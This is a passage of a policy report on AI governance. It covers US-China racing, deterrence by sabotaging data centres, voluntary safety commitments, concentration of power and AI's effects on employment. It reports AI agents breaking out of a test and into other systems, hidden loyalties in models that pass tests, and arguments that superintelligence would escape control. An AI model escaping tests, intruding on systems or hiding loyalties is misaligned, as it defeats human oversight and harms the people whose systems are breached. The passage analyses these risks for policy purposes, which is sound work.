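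They also take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They argue that no rival is certain to, and that racing can provoke the race a country fears. In 2025 they did not think a true race had begun, partly because governments were investing relatively little and many leading models were open-weight. That had become harder to believe by May 2026, when Anthropic was reporting that Chinese companies seemed to be keeping their best models private.

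### Keeping a lead

Anthropic agrees that a close race is dangerous, but it wants the United States to respond by getting further ahead. It argues that if Chinese models are only slightly behind, American companies will feel pressure to release products before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. It also fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use advanced AI to automate repression.

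Anthropic wants the United States to have a 12-to-24-month lead over China in AI by 2028. The United States would achieve this by stopping chip smuggling, ending Chinese companies' access to restricted chips in foreign data centres, and preventing them from training on American models' answers. The American advantage in hardware is already large. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The company supports safety talks with China but thinks they would go best if America were far ahead.

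A big lead removes the leader's fear, because the leader can slow down for a few months without losing, but it makes the other side more afraid. China might respond by racing harder, stealing models or attacking data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that no superpower would accept a large disadvantage in AI.

A lead also improves safety only if the leader uses some of it to slow down. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028, so it is hard to see when the leader would slow down. Anthropic has a commercial interest in restrictions on its Chinese competitors, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed slowing American development too.

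### Deterring a race by threatening sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think a country that tried to dominate the world with AI would provoke its rivals into wrecking the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could first spy on the developer, then secretly corrupt its training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the computers that control a data centre's cooling or power and, as a last resort, bomb the building.

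They believe this is already the situation. Data centres above ground cannot withstand modern missiles, and building one deep underground could take three to five times as long. In the game, the threat of sabotage penalizes racing without requiring a treaty. To keep sabotage from causing a wider war, they want governments to make clear which actions would provoke which responses, put large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals can spare data centres that only run consumer services.

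They prefer this to a voluntary moratorium, which they expect to fail because armies want the same dangerous abilities that would trigger it. They also doubt that countries would keep a treaty without verification and the threat of force. This is a good objection to a voluntary moratorium, but a weaker one to the MIRI treaty, which includes both.

Deterrence also has serious problems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that attacks on data centres would not stop progress in algorithms and chips, so the delay would probably be temporary. Every important leader would also have to believe the threat. If developers learned to resist hacking and secret sabotage, missile strikes would be the only option left, and a mistaken report about what a rival was training could start a nuclear war.

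Secret sabotage is also a poor warning, because a government that mistakes it for a software bug will fix the bug and try again. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, see it as an advantage that some attacks would look like ordinary faults in training.

Sabotage might still gain time in an emergency. It makes more sense as a way to enforce an agreed limit, as in the MIRI treaty, than as a substitute for one, because a country is less likely to exceed a limit by accident if it helped set it.

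### Where the United States and China stand

The United States federal government described its aim in the title of its action plan, *Winning the Race* (2025). At the White House in September 2026, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

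China is publicly more open to international rules, but not to rules that would keep it behind. Its Foreign Ministry wants a fair system of global governance centred on the United Nations and is willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reports that the ministry accused Amodei of fearmongering when he called for a slowdown and continued restrictions on chip sales to China.

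The two governments have made some limited agreements. During President Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in September, they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

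In Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi agreed that people should remain involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work and that the US was tightening restrictions on Chinese companies at the same time. The agreement is about autonomy, so it would still allow a general-purpose model to recommend targets to an officer.

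None of these agreements limits the AI that either country can build. The incident channel may be the most useful for a future ban, because it could change what each government believes about the danger. If Chinese officials learned in detail how OpenAI's agents broke out of their test, they would have better evidence than an American company's warnings, which they have reason to distrust.

### The voluntary commitments of 2026

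OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Basu describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. It refers only vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Amodei said it was only "a start".

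Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed in December on dates, which the accord had lacked. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

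A company could keep all of these promises while training the most powerful model it can. Audits might eventually help companies trust each other, but the accord does little to change the race as long as nobody has to act on the auditors' findings. All six signatories are American, so they still have to compete with Chinese companies that have not signed. Internal safety teams are also of limited use if managers can ignore them. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into other systems.

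## Checking who gains power

Managers who can overrule their safety staff have the final say over what an AI system does. Every response to catastrophic risk gives somebody that kind of power, whether a company, a minister or an international council. A policy could therefore prevent one catastrophe, such as loss of control, while making it easier for another, such as a permanent dictatorship, to happen.

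### Five questions

The same questions apply to any option.

| Question | Reassuring answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the strongest systems? | Many owners who do not depend on each other | One company, agency or leader |
| Who can switch them off? | Several institutions, including some outside the owner's control | Only the owner, or nobody |
| Who grants permission? | A public body that gives reasons and must obey the courts | An official who can favour friends, or the companies themselves |
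| Who watches whom? | Inspectors watch the owners, and courts and the press watch the inspectors | The government watches everyone and nobody watches the government |
| Who can undo the arrangement? | Voters, legislators or judges, soon enough to matter | Only the people who benefit from it |

The answers should still be acceptable if the worst plausible person takes over, because companies get new owners and countries get new leaders. The answers also have to be considered together. A country with ten AI companies seems to have dispersed power, but if all ten rent chips from one supplier, that supplier can switch them all off.

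The test is based on the old constitutional idea of checks and balances. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) applies this idea to AI and calls for institutions that let each major actor in society constrain the others.

### How continued development could help a coup

If development continues as it is, the strongest systems will belong to a few companies. Governments have much less experience of building them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted in *Import AI 435* (2025) that Meta had written software to train models on more than 100,000 chips at once, while the largest American government training run he had found used a few thousand.

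*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Plotters have always needed soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or talk. If a coup needs 1,000 people and each has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. If AI replaces most of those people and the plot needs only ten, the chance is about 90%.

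A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only the leader. A developer could give a military system a secret loyalty, so that it passes every test but obeys the developer at the decisive moment. A few executives could keep exclusive access to a model better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy and weapons design. Plotters might not need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other units stayed out of the way.

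Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders search the models for hidden loyalties, and share powerful abilities with several independent bodies. These are useful precautions, but training a model to refuse doesn't protect against someone who can use a version without the refusals. Companies already keep such versions for testing. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on the models that broke into Hugging Face.

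### The intelligence curse

People could also lose their influence slowly and legally. Drago and Laine (2025) point out in *The Intelligence Curse* that most modern governments get their money by taxing productive people. This gives rulers a reason to pay for schools, courts and roads, and gives citizens some bargaining power. If AI could do nearly all work more cheaply, rulers and companies would have less reason to invest in people. For example, a government would no longer gain future taxpayers by funding schools, even if parents still wanted human teachers.

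They draw a comparison with countries that depend on oil or minerals, where governments can become rich without a productive population. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and in each, a single autocrat had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per 1,000 in 2010.

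Resource wealth does not determine how a ruler behaves. Drago and Laine cite research suggesting that Gulf rulers built welfare states partly because they feared revolt, but they expect surveillance and cheap armed drones to remove that fear. Norway, their more hopeful case, has an oil fund worth over $300,000 per citizen, but it was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. This suggests that institutions for sharing the gains from AI should exist before most of the gains arrive.

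Government accounts could give early warning that AI companies are gaining power. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75%. If taxes on AI companies reached oil revenue's share in these two countries, governments would depend more on a few firms than on their citizens' work.

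### Whether anyone would keep the power

Coup plotters and rulers could benefit only if the AI kept obeying them. In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre (2025) argues that superintelligence would absorb power from its makers instead of giving it to them. He defines meaningful control as the ability to understand a system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He thinks people could not control an opponent that was faster and better at strategy, and that competition would push them to hand over decisions even if they could.

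He illustrates the problem with a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the company's speed. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the staff have 400 hours, or ten working weeks, to act. As Clark retells it, even well-meaning staff find ways around someone so slow. An AI could therefore have good goals and still leave people with no real decisions to make.

Slow owners do control fast organisations. Shareholders may meet only once a year, but they can set rules and dismiss directors. This works because courts, auditors and police enforce the rules between meetings. Aguirre's case is strongest for a superintelligence that could outmanoeuvre those institutions too, and weaker for AI at about human level. He accepts that developers might control a superintelligence if they built it from formally verified systems and expanded its abilities gradually, but they would have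 to reverse almost all their current priorities.

The coup argument and Aguirre's argument can both be right, at different levels of AI capability. An AI that could defeat an army but not escape its owner's control would make its owner a dictator, while a more capable AI might take power from the owner. A coup could also lead to loss of control, as a reader pointed out in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*. The plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them, and could not easily use other people to supervise it.

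Making AI more obedient reduces the danger of misalignment but increases the danger of misuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that a few people in control of AGI could take over humanity in whatever way they preferred, including by manipulating the public into accepting them. It concludes that "plausibly, no human can be trusted with that amount of power."

The arguments lead to different policies. Drago and Laine want to spread AI widely so that nobody can monopolise it. If Aguirre is right, this would give more people the chance to build uncontrollable AI. Drago and Laine acknowledge that the right policy depends on how quickly AI can improve itself. If improvement is slow, a world full of capable AI can resist one rogue system, but if it is very fast, the priority is to make sure that nobody creates one. They expected slow improvement when they wrote in April 2025. That assumption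 is riskier now that AI is inventing new algorithms.

### Narrow systems and their owners

Building only specialised AI would make a complete takeover harder. No single system could replace soldiers, officials and workers, so a would-be dictator would need many systems from different suppliers, and people to coordinate them.

Controllable narrow AI would still do what its owner wanted, so a tyrant could use it to strengthen an authoritarian state. Face recognition is a narrow task, and the software will search for any faces the police choose. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, compared records of unrest in China with local governments' purchases of face-recognition AI. It found that unrest led officials to buy more of the software, and that the purchases reduced later unrest.

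Targeting systems could remove another check on rulers, the ability of soldiers to refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. A fleet of armed drones would have given the plotters another way to attack. Giving a person a veto over each strike helps only if that person is willing to use it.

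A monopolist is a smaller threat when AI is narrow. The owner of the only good drug-design system could charge very high prices and decide which diseases to work on, but would gain little influence over farming or the army. The owner of an AGI could enter every industry at once.

There are several ways to limit these owners, and each works best against a different kind of abuse.

**Dispersed ownership** makes it harder for one company to dominate. Drago and Laine compare bronze weapons, which were so scarce that a small warrior elite could control the battlefield, with iron ones, which whole armies could carry. Competition law could similarly stop one firm from buying all the best specialised systems, but it does less to restrain a government, which can buy from every firm.

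**Public provision** would let people use a system without depending on a private owner. National weather services already publish forecasts for everyone, and a public laboratory could offer drug-discovery tools. Public provision would be a poor remedy for surveillance systems, because people have most reason to fear those when the government owns them.

Open-weight models give people AI that a company cannot withdraw. Clark describes tests by Stanford University and Together AI on about a million queries. Open models small enough to run on people's own machines accurately answered 88.7% of single-turn chat and reasoning queries, up from 23% in 2023. But the tests did not cover long conversations or difficult projects. A laptop would also be little defence against a government with 100,000 chips. Because these models are general-purpose, a strict narrow-only policy would prohibit them.

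Laws can restrict what owners do. The EU's AI Act, for example, bars police from using live face recognition in public places except for purposes such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack. The Act does not cover national security. Laws like this work where judges can overrule the government, so they offer the least protection to people living under a dictator.

### Who gains power from a ban

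An effective capability ban does best on the first question in the test. If nobody has AGI, no ruler can use it to stage a coup or do without workers. A full ban would also remove surveillance and targeting software, but people would lose medical and scientific tools that might improve their lives.

Drago and Laine nevertheless oppose pausing AI because they think a pause requires a "dramatic concentration of power". They point to a proposal by PauseAI, a campaign group, under which a global body would decide when anyone could train a model with more than a billion parameters, even if individual countries objected. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, was larger than that. PauseAI concedes that centralisation could create "a single point of failure".

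This objection is strong against a single government project that builds AGI in secret, which Drago and Laine also criticise. It is weaker against a body that can only forbid AGI. That body could do serious damage by refusing permission unfairly, but it would not gain control of AGI systems. The difference would disappear if the body later built superintelligence itself, as Scher and colleagues suggest might happen under international supervision once their ban ends.

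Exemptions for governments are the biggest danger in a ban. If a law stopped companies but let armies and intelligence services continue, the state would have the only advanced systems, and the public would know less about them. On this test, such a law could be worse than no ban. The MIRI treaty binds governments as well as companies, but its two-member council lets the United States and China control permissions for everyone else.

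Officials could also enforce a ban selectively. Under ControlAI's draft, a Home Secretary could halt the lawful work of a firm that had criticised the government and leave a friendlier competitor alone. A single official decision can cause wide disruption, as when an order temporarily took Claude Fable 5 away from all its users. The law could reduce the risk of favouritism by requiring officials to publish every permission and refusal, and by letting companies appeal quickly to a court.

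Whether a ban protects established companies depends on its design. A fixed limit for everyone makes the leaders stop and lets smaller firms catch up, while a licensing system lets the leaders keep improving if they can afford the lawyers, auditors and safety tests. Aguirre's compute caps therefore protect established companies less than his licences do, though companies just below a cap would still keep their customers and data.

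### How much surveillance a ban needs

Who would lose privacy under a ban depends mainly on how many chips the forbidden work needs. As long as that work needs thousands, inspectors can concentrate on large data centres and chip factories. The MIRI treaty's threshold of 16 H100s would affect some universities and small firms, but hardly anyone has that many at home.

The threshold would have to fall as algorithms improved. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a threshold that starts at 16 chips must fall to 16 ÷ 3ᵗ chips after *t* years to keep preventing the same work.

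| Years after the ban begins | H100s needed for the same work |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16 |
| 1 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.2 |

A fifth of an H100's computing power is roughly that of a top gaming card. After four years, officials would therefore have to inspect private homes, accept that some people could do the forbidden work, or slow down research on algorithms, which would mean monitoring scientists instead of homes.

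The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme form of surveillance, the "High-tech Panopticon", which Drago and Laine quote as a warning. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that sent recordings to AI for analysis. If the AI flagged something suspicious, an officer could demand an explanation or send the police. Bostrom was considering how a society might survive if ordinary individuals could easily cause mass destruction. No major draft ban on AI includes anything similar, but a government that kept enforcing a limit after the necessary hardware became cheap would face pressure to move toward such surveillance.

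Continued development also carries surveillance risks. A government with unrestricted AI could monitor its citizens far more cheaply than it can now, without needing a ban as an excuse. An assessment of a ban should therefore compare its inspectors' powers with the surveillance the government could otherwise carry out.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes its own regulation to serve itself instead of the public. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI czar, has accused leading AI companies of seeking it.

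The dispute grew in September 2026, when Amodei called for slower development. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading AI company, that companies in democratic countries follow common rules, and that governments coordinate with China. Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* that Sacks asked why the companies needed the government's permission to slow down. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks wanted product liability, not government approvals, to discipline companies. Axios reported in December that he called Amodei's more detailed November plan "regulatory capture".

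Sacks is right that a company can slow down without a law, but its competitors may not follow. His alternative is reasonable for ordinary harms, and Europe's strict product-liability rules will provide some evidence after they take effect on 9 December. It would be much less useful against the largest harms, because no company could pay for them.

People who want regulation have made the capture argument too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but thinks all his proposals benefit Anthropic. He is especially doubtful about the embedded evaluators. Anthropic advertises some entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator earning $80,000 would have a strong reason to apply for one. If the AI industry's backers paid the evaluators more, the evaluators would depend on the people they were supposed to check.

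Amodei compared the evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires banks to accept supervisors and can impose heavy fines. He thinks evaluators without that backing would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed in 2001. He proposes stronger public enforcement. Similarly, Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

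The charge of regulatory capture is most convincing against voluntary audits and licences that only rich companies can afford. It is less convincing against the Sanders-Casar bill, under which a company could be dissolved and its staff imprisoned. Capture could still come later, because a new department would need experts and most of them work in the industry. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by funding inspectors through a compulsory levy, paying them competitively and barring them from joining a company for several years after inspecting it.

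### Shared control and expiry dates

Governments could divide the power to permit dangerous work. Suppose each of five governments has an independent 10% chance of being willing to abuse that power. If one government decides alone, the risk is 10%. If any three of the five must agree, the chance that at least three would be willing is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

Chip makers could design their hardware so that a large cluster would run only with approval from several governments. The protection would be much weaker if the governments were close allies or all relied on advice from the same company. Stopping a training run should take fewer votes than approving one, because a mistaken delay is usually easier to repair than a dangerous model. But if one government could stop any project indefinitely, it could use safety as an excuse to hold back a rival.

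Governments often keep powers they gained in a crisis, and Drago and Laine fear this would happen after an AI disaster. Expiry dates give legislators a chance to take those powers back. The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of September 2001, shows the value and limits of expiry dates. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress briefly extended the deadline, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. One of the other two, which let investigators demand business records, lapsed in 2020.

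For AI, expiry dates make more sense for the enforcement powers than for the prohibition. Parliament could, for example, require a fresh vote every two years on the Home Secretary's power to halt projects, while keeping superintelligence illegal until it voted to lift the ban. If the prohibition had a fixed end date, companies could collect chips and prepare training runs for the day it expired.

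## Estimating the effect on jobs and wages

A ban on superintelligence could leave millions of people competing with the AI already on sale, and a policy of building only specialised systems could eliminate particular trades. How many workers either policy would protect depends on which parts of their jobs AI can do, and on how demand changes for the parts it can't do.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

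*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats production as a list of tasks, each done by people or machines. A job is a bundle of these tasks. A radiologist, for example, reads scans, discusses them with surgeons, takes tissue samples and trains junior doctors.

Software that reads scans takes over one task in a radiologist's job, which by itself reduces the need for radiologists. It also makes scans cheaper, so doctors may order more of them, and each extra patient creates work that the software cannot do. New tasks can also appear, such as investigating cases where the software and the radiologist disagree. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slow growth of American employment in the three decades before 2019 partly to automation displacing workers faster and to new tasks being created more slowly.

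A simple formula gives the gain in productivity:

productivity gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks,

where each task counts in proportion to its cost. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output, of which workers receive 60 and the owners of capital 40. AI takes over tasks that make up 5% of all costs, which people used to do, and does them 30% more cheaply. Productivity rises by 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5%. These numbers are illustrative.

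Total wages can fall even though the economy has grown. If each task keeps the same share of total spending, workers' share of output falls from 60% to 55%. Total wages then fall from 60 to 55.8 (0.55 × 101.5), a 7% drop. New tasks would have to bring workers another 4.1% of output to restore total wages to 60.

If the AI saved 80% instead of 30%, output would rise by 4% and wages would fall only to 57.2. So for a given set of tasks, workers do worst when the AI is barely cheaper than they were. Economists call such inventions "so-so technologies".

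Acemoglu's 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* puts the affected share at 4.6% and the saving at 14.4%, which gives a gain of about 0.7% over ten years. He wrote it before AI agents could work alone for hours, so his affected share is probably too low now.

### Whether narrow AI spares workers

A narrow system does only one task, but that task can make up most of a job. In the early twentieth century, connecting telephone calls was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the US telephone network. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that the switches eliminated most of these jobs. Later generations of young women were just as likely to be employed, because secretarial and service work grew. But ten years later, women who had been operators were more likely than similar women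 to have lower-paid jobs or to have stopped working.

A mechanical switch was about as narrow as a technology can be. A self-driving lorry is a modern equivalent, since it does a single job that millions of people do for a living.

But the switch could not type letters or serve meals, so young women could do that work instead. A general-purpose system such as AGI can enter many occupations at once, including the ones that displaced workers would otherwise move to. It can also take over new tasks as they appear, such as investigating disagreements between a hospital's doctors and its software.

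People might still have work, because AI needs chips and electricity and some customers want to deal with a person, but their wages could be low. If AI could do an hour of a bookkeeper's work for $2, few employers would pay a bookkeeper much more than that. AI Futures Project expects that few people would have jobs even under its own plan for slower development.

Narrow AI therefore still displaces workers, though there are usually other jobs they can move to. That may be little comfort to someone who spent 20 years acquiring their skills.

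### AI that makes workers more valuable

Some economists would rather change what AI is designed to do than limit its breadth. In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson argue for tools that let people take on harder work. An electrician might use one to diagnose an unfamiliar fault instead of calling a specialist. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford argues in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that AI built to imitate people makes them easier to replace and weakens their bargaining power, and that people remain indispensable when AI does things they cannot do.

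Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support workers, some of whom were given such a tool. It suggested replies, which the workers could use or ignore. Workers with the tool resolved about 14% more problems an hour on average, and the newest and least skilled improved by about a third.

A tool that helps workers can still reduce the number of jobs. If a company's workers become 14% more productive and the number of customers with problems stays the same, the company needs about 12% fewer workers (1 − 1/1.14). If lower costs bring in enough new business, it needs more workers than before. When productivity rises by a small percentage *g* and the price falls by the same percentage, employment changes by roughly (*e* − 1) × *g*, where *e* is the percentage increase in sales for each 1% cut in price, so employment grows only if *e* is above 1.

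Employers also choose tools to cut costs, and wages are often their largest cost. Even if a developer designs software to advise staff, a manager can use it to run the office with fewer people.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson argue that the tax system distorts an employer's choice between workers and software. An American employer pays 7.65% in payroll taxes on most wages, so a worker on $50,000 costs $53,825. If software does the same work for $52,000, the employer saves money by buying it, even though the worker would be cheaper without the tax. They propose taxing labour and equipment more equally and funding research on tools that support workers. More equal taxes would change close decisions like this one, but an employer who could buy the software for $5,000 would still buy it.

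AI can support workers without being narrow, as the customer-support tool did using a general-purpose language model. Narrow AI could also replace workers, as a scan reader might replace radiologists.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most prominent evidence of job losses comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, tracked 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of American firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks large language models could do or speed up.

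Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap had been 15% a year earlier. Firms were hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and employment across the whole sample grew by about 6%.

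The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly used AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mainly used it to help with their own work. This pattern gives some support to the idea of worker-supporting AI, but it reflects how people use AI and does not show that developers could have prevented the losses by designing it differently.

*Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) is the main reply. According to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), Iscenko and Curto Millet found that exposed occupations are concentrated in industries sensitive to interest rates, such as finance and information, and that job advertisements began to fall before ChatGPT existed. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, raised a similar objection, saying that unemployment among graduates began to rise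 relative to other workers around April 2022 (Fortune, 2026).

Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), replied that interest rates are a poor explanation for a fall concentrated among beginners. The gap has also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But they concede that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of it predates ChatGPT, and that it is larger in their data than in national surveys. They do not claim to have measured how much of it AI caused.

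In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a government household survey to compare recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 with that in earlier summers, and with unemployment among older graduates and young people without a degree. They found no significant increase, even after counting as unemployed those graduates who wanted a job but had not been looking for one.

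Both results can be true. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café lowers employment in jobs exposed to AI without adding to unemployment. That person has still lost income and experience, so a normal unemployment rate is only partly reassuring.

An effect may also be starting to appear in unemployment figures. The think tank EIG (2025) found that unemployment among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI rose by 0.3 percentage points between 2022 and early 2025, and by more among the least exposed. But Kaymak (2026), using later data in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young, because people are taking longer to find work.

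The national effect is still small. The Dallas Fed found that the share of employment made up by young workers in highly exposed occupations fell from 16.4% to 15.5% between November 2022 and September 2025. People aged 20 to 24 are only about 9% of the labour force, so if those percentages are shares of employment within that age group, the missing jobs amount to less than 0.1% of the labour force. The Richmond Fed estimates that highly exposed workers account for at most a third of the decline in the rate at which unemployed people find jobs.

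Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, examined 154 million employment records from 41 countries. In foreign branches of companies that adopted AI, junior staff became a smaller share of the workforce, mainly because the number of senior staff grew. A smaller junior share is therefore weak evidence that juniors lost their jobs.

Findings on pay are less consistent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms were adjusting employment rather than basic salaries. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations and found that real wage growth was 6.7% lower in highly exposed occupations after 2023, but found no effect on employment. The fall in wage growth was largest among the lowest earners, whose pay had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, so some of it may be a return to normal.

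### Layoffs and the November figures

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers usually lay off more than 1.5 million people a month.

The count leaves out jobs that companies never filled or did not refill after workers left, and the payroll evidence suggests that these make up most of the effect. It may also include ordinary cuts that managers blamed on AI because that sounded better than poor sales. The monthly numbers are erratic. In a separate count, the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas found a record 38,579 AI-related cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. Goldman's own model estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June.

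The bank also estimates that construction jobs linked to data centres have risen by 319,000 above the normal trend since 2022. Subtracting one number from the other would be a mistake, because the construction jobs end when the data centres are finished and few of them go to laid-off workers such as graphic designers.

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, although analysts had expected them to add about 90,000 (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). Unemployment fell to 4.0%, but only because about 178,000 people left the labour force. Over the year, wages rose 3% and prices rose 3.7%.

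AI does not explain the U.S. job losses in November well. Hotels, restaurants and other leisure businesses lost 31,000 jobs, transport and warehousing 13,000, and government 12,000. Chatbots can do little of the work in a restaurant kitchen or a warehouse. Manufacturing gained 13,000 jobs, helped by investment in AI. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) cited high interest rates and inflation as reasons for weak hiring.

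Nobody can yet attribute the November job losses, the shrinking labour force or the fall in real wages to AI. AI more plausibly explains part of the weak hiring of young people in exposed occupations, but researchers do not know how much.

### What a halt or a ban would change

The task model gives a rough comparison of the policies. Suppose that AI now does 2% of tasks, measured by cost, that existing models could do 5% once companies finish adopting them, and that future models could do 20%. Assume again that AI saves 30% on each task and that, without AI, workers would receive 60% of output. These numbers are also invented.

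| Policy | Tasks done by AI | Output compared with no AI | Total wages compared with no AI, before any new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 0% | No change | No change |
| AI use frozen at today's level | 2% | +0.6% | −2.8% |
| Halt to new models | 5% | +1.5% | −7.0% |
| Continued development | 20% | +6.0% | −29.3% |

A halt would prevent most of the loss in this example, but wages would keep falling as companies found more uses for the models they already had. Lichtenberg reports that 25% of American workplaces used AI in Goldman's latest count and that 28.2% expected to use it within six months. A capability ban that let ordinary chatbots improve up to a limit would fall between the last two rows.

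A sudden halt could also bring some layoffs forward. Goldman thinks AI could displace one in 11 workers. It also thinks companies will probably wait for a recession to make the cuts, as they have with earlier kinds of automation (Lichtenberg, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, 2026). American investment in AI hardware has risen by $697 billion since 2022, an increase equal to 2.1% of GDP. If a halt made much of that spending collapse, it could cause a recession while companies still had the models they needed to replace staff. A gradual halt would be safer for employment.

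A full ban would reverse some displacement, because companies would need people to write the routine code and answer the customer queries that AI now handles. Not everyone would get their old job back, because some have retired or moved to other work, and employers might offer less service instead of rehiring.

If the loss would otherwise continue at 11,000 jobs a month, ending it would save about 132,000 jobs in a year. A full ban would also stop work at AI companies and chip factories, as well as the construction that supports up to 319,000 jobs. Total employment could therefore fall in the first year, even if the ban protected office workers later. Everyone, including patients and customers whose jobs were never at risk, would lose the output that AI adds.

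A strict policy of building only specialised AI would have almost the same effect on office workers' jobs as a full ban. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured exposure to large language models, which are general-purpose, so the policy would remove the technology behind most of the suspected job losses. It would not protect lorry drivers, because self-driving systems are specialised and would still be allowed.

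### Taxes, income support and retraining

Governments can also let AI displace workers and compensate them. In the last row of the table, total output is 106, of which workers receive 42.4 and owners 63.6. Workers lose 17.6 and owners gain 23.6, so a tax of about three quarters of the owners' gain could cover the workers' loss. A full ban would protect the same wages but give up the extra 6 units of output.

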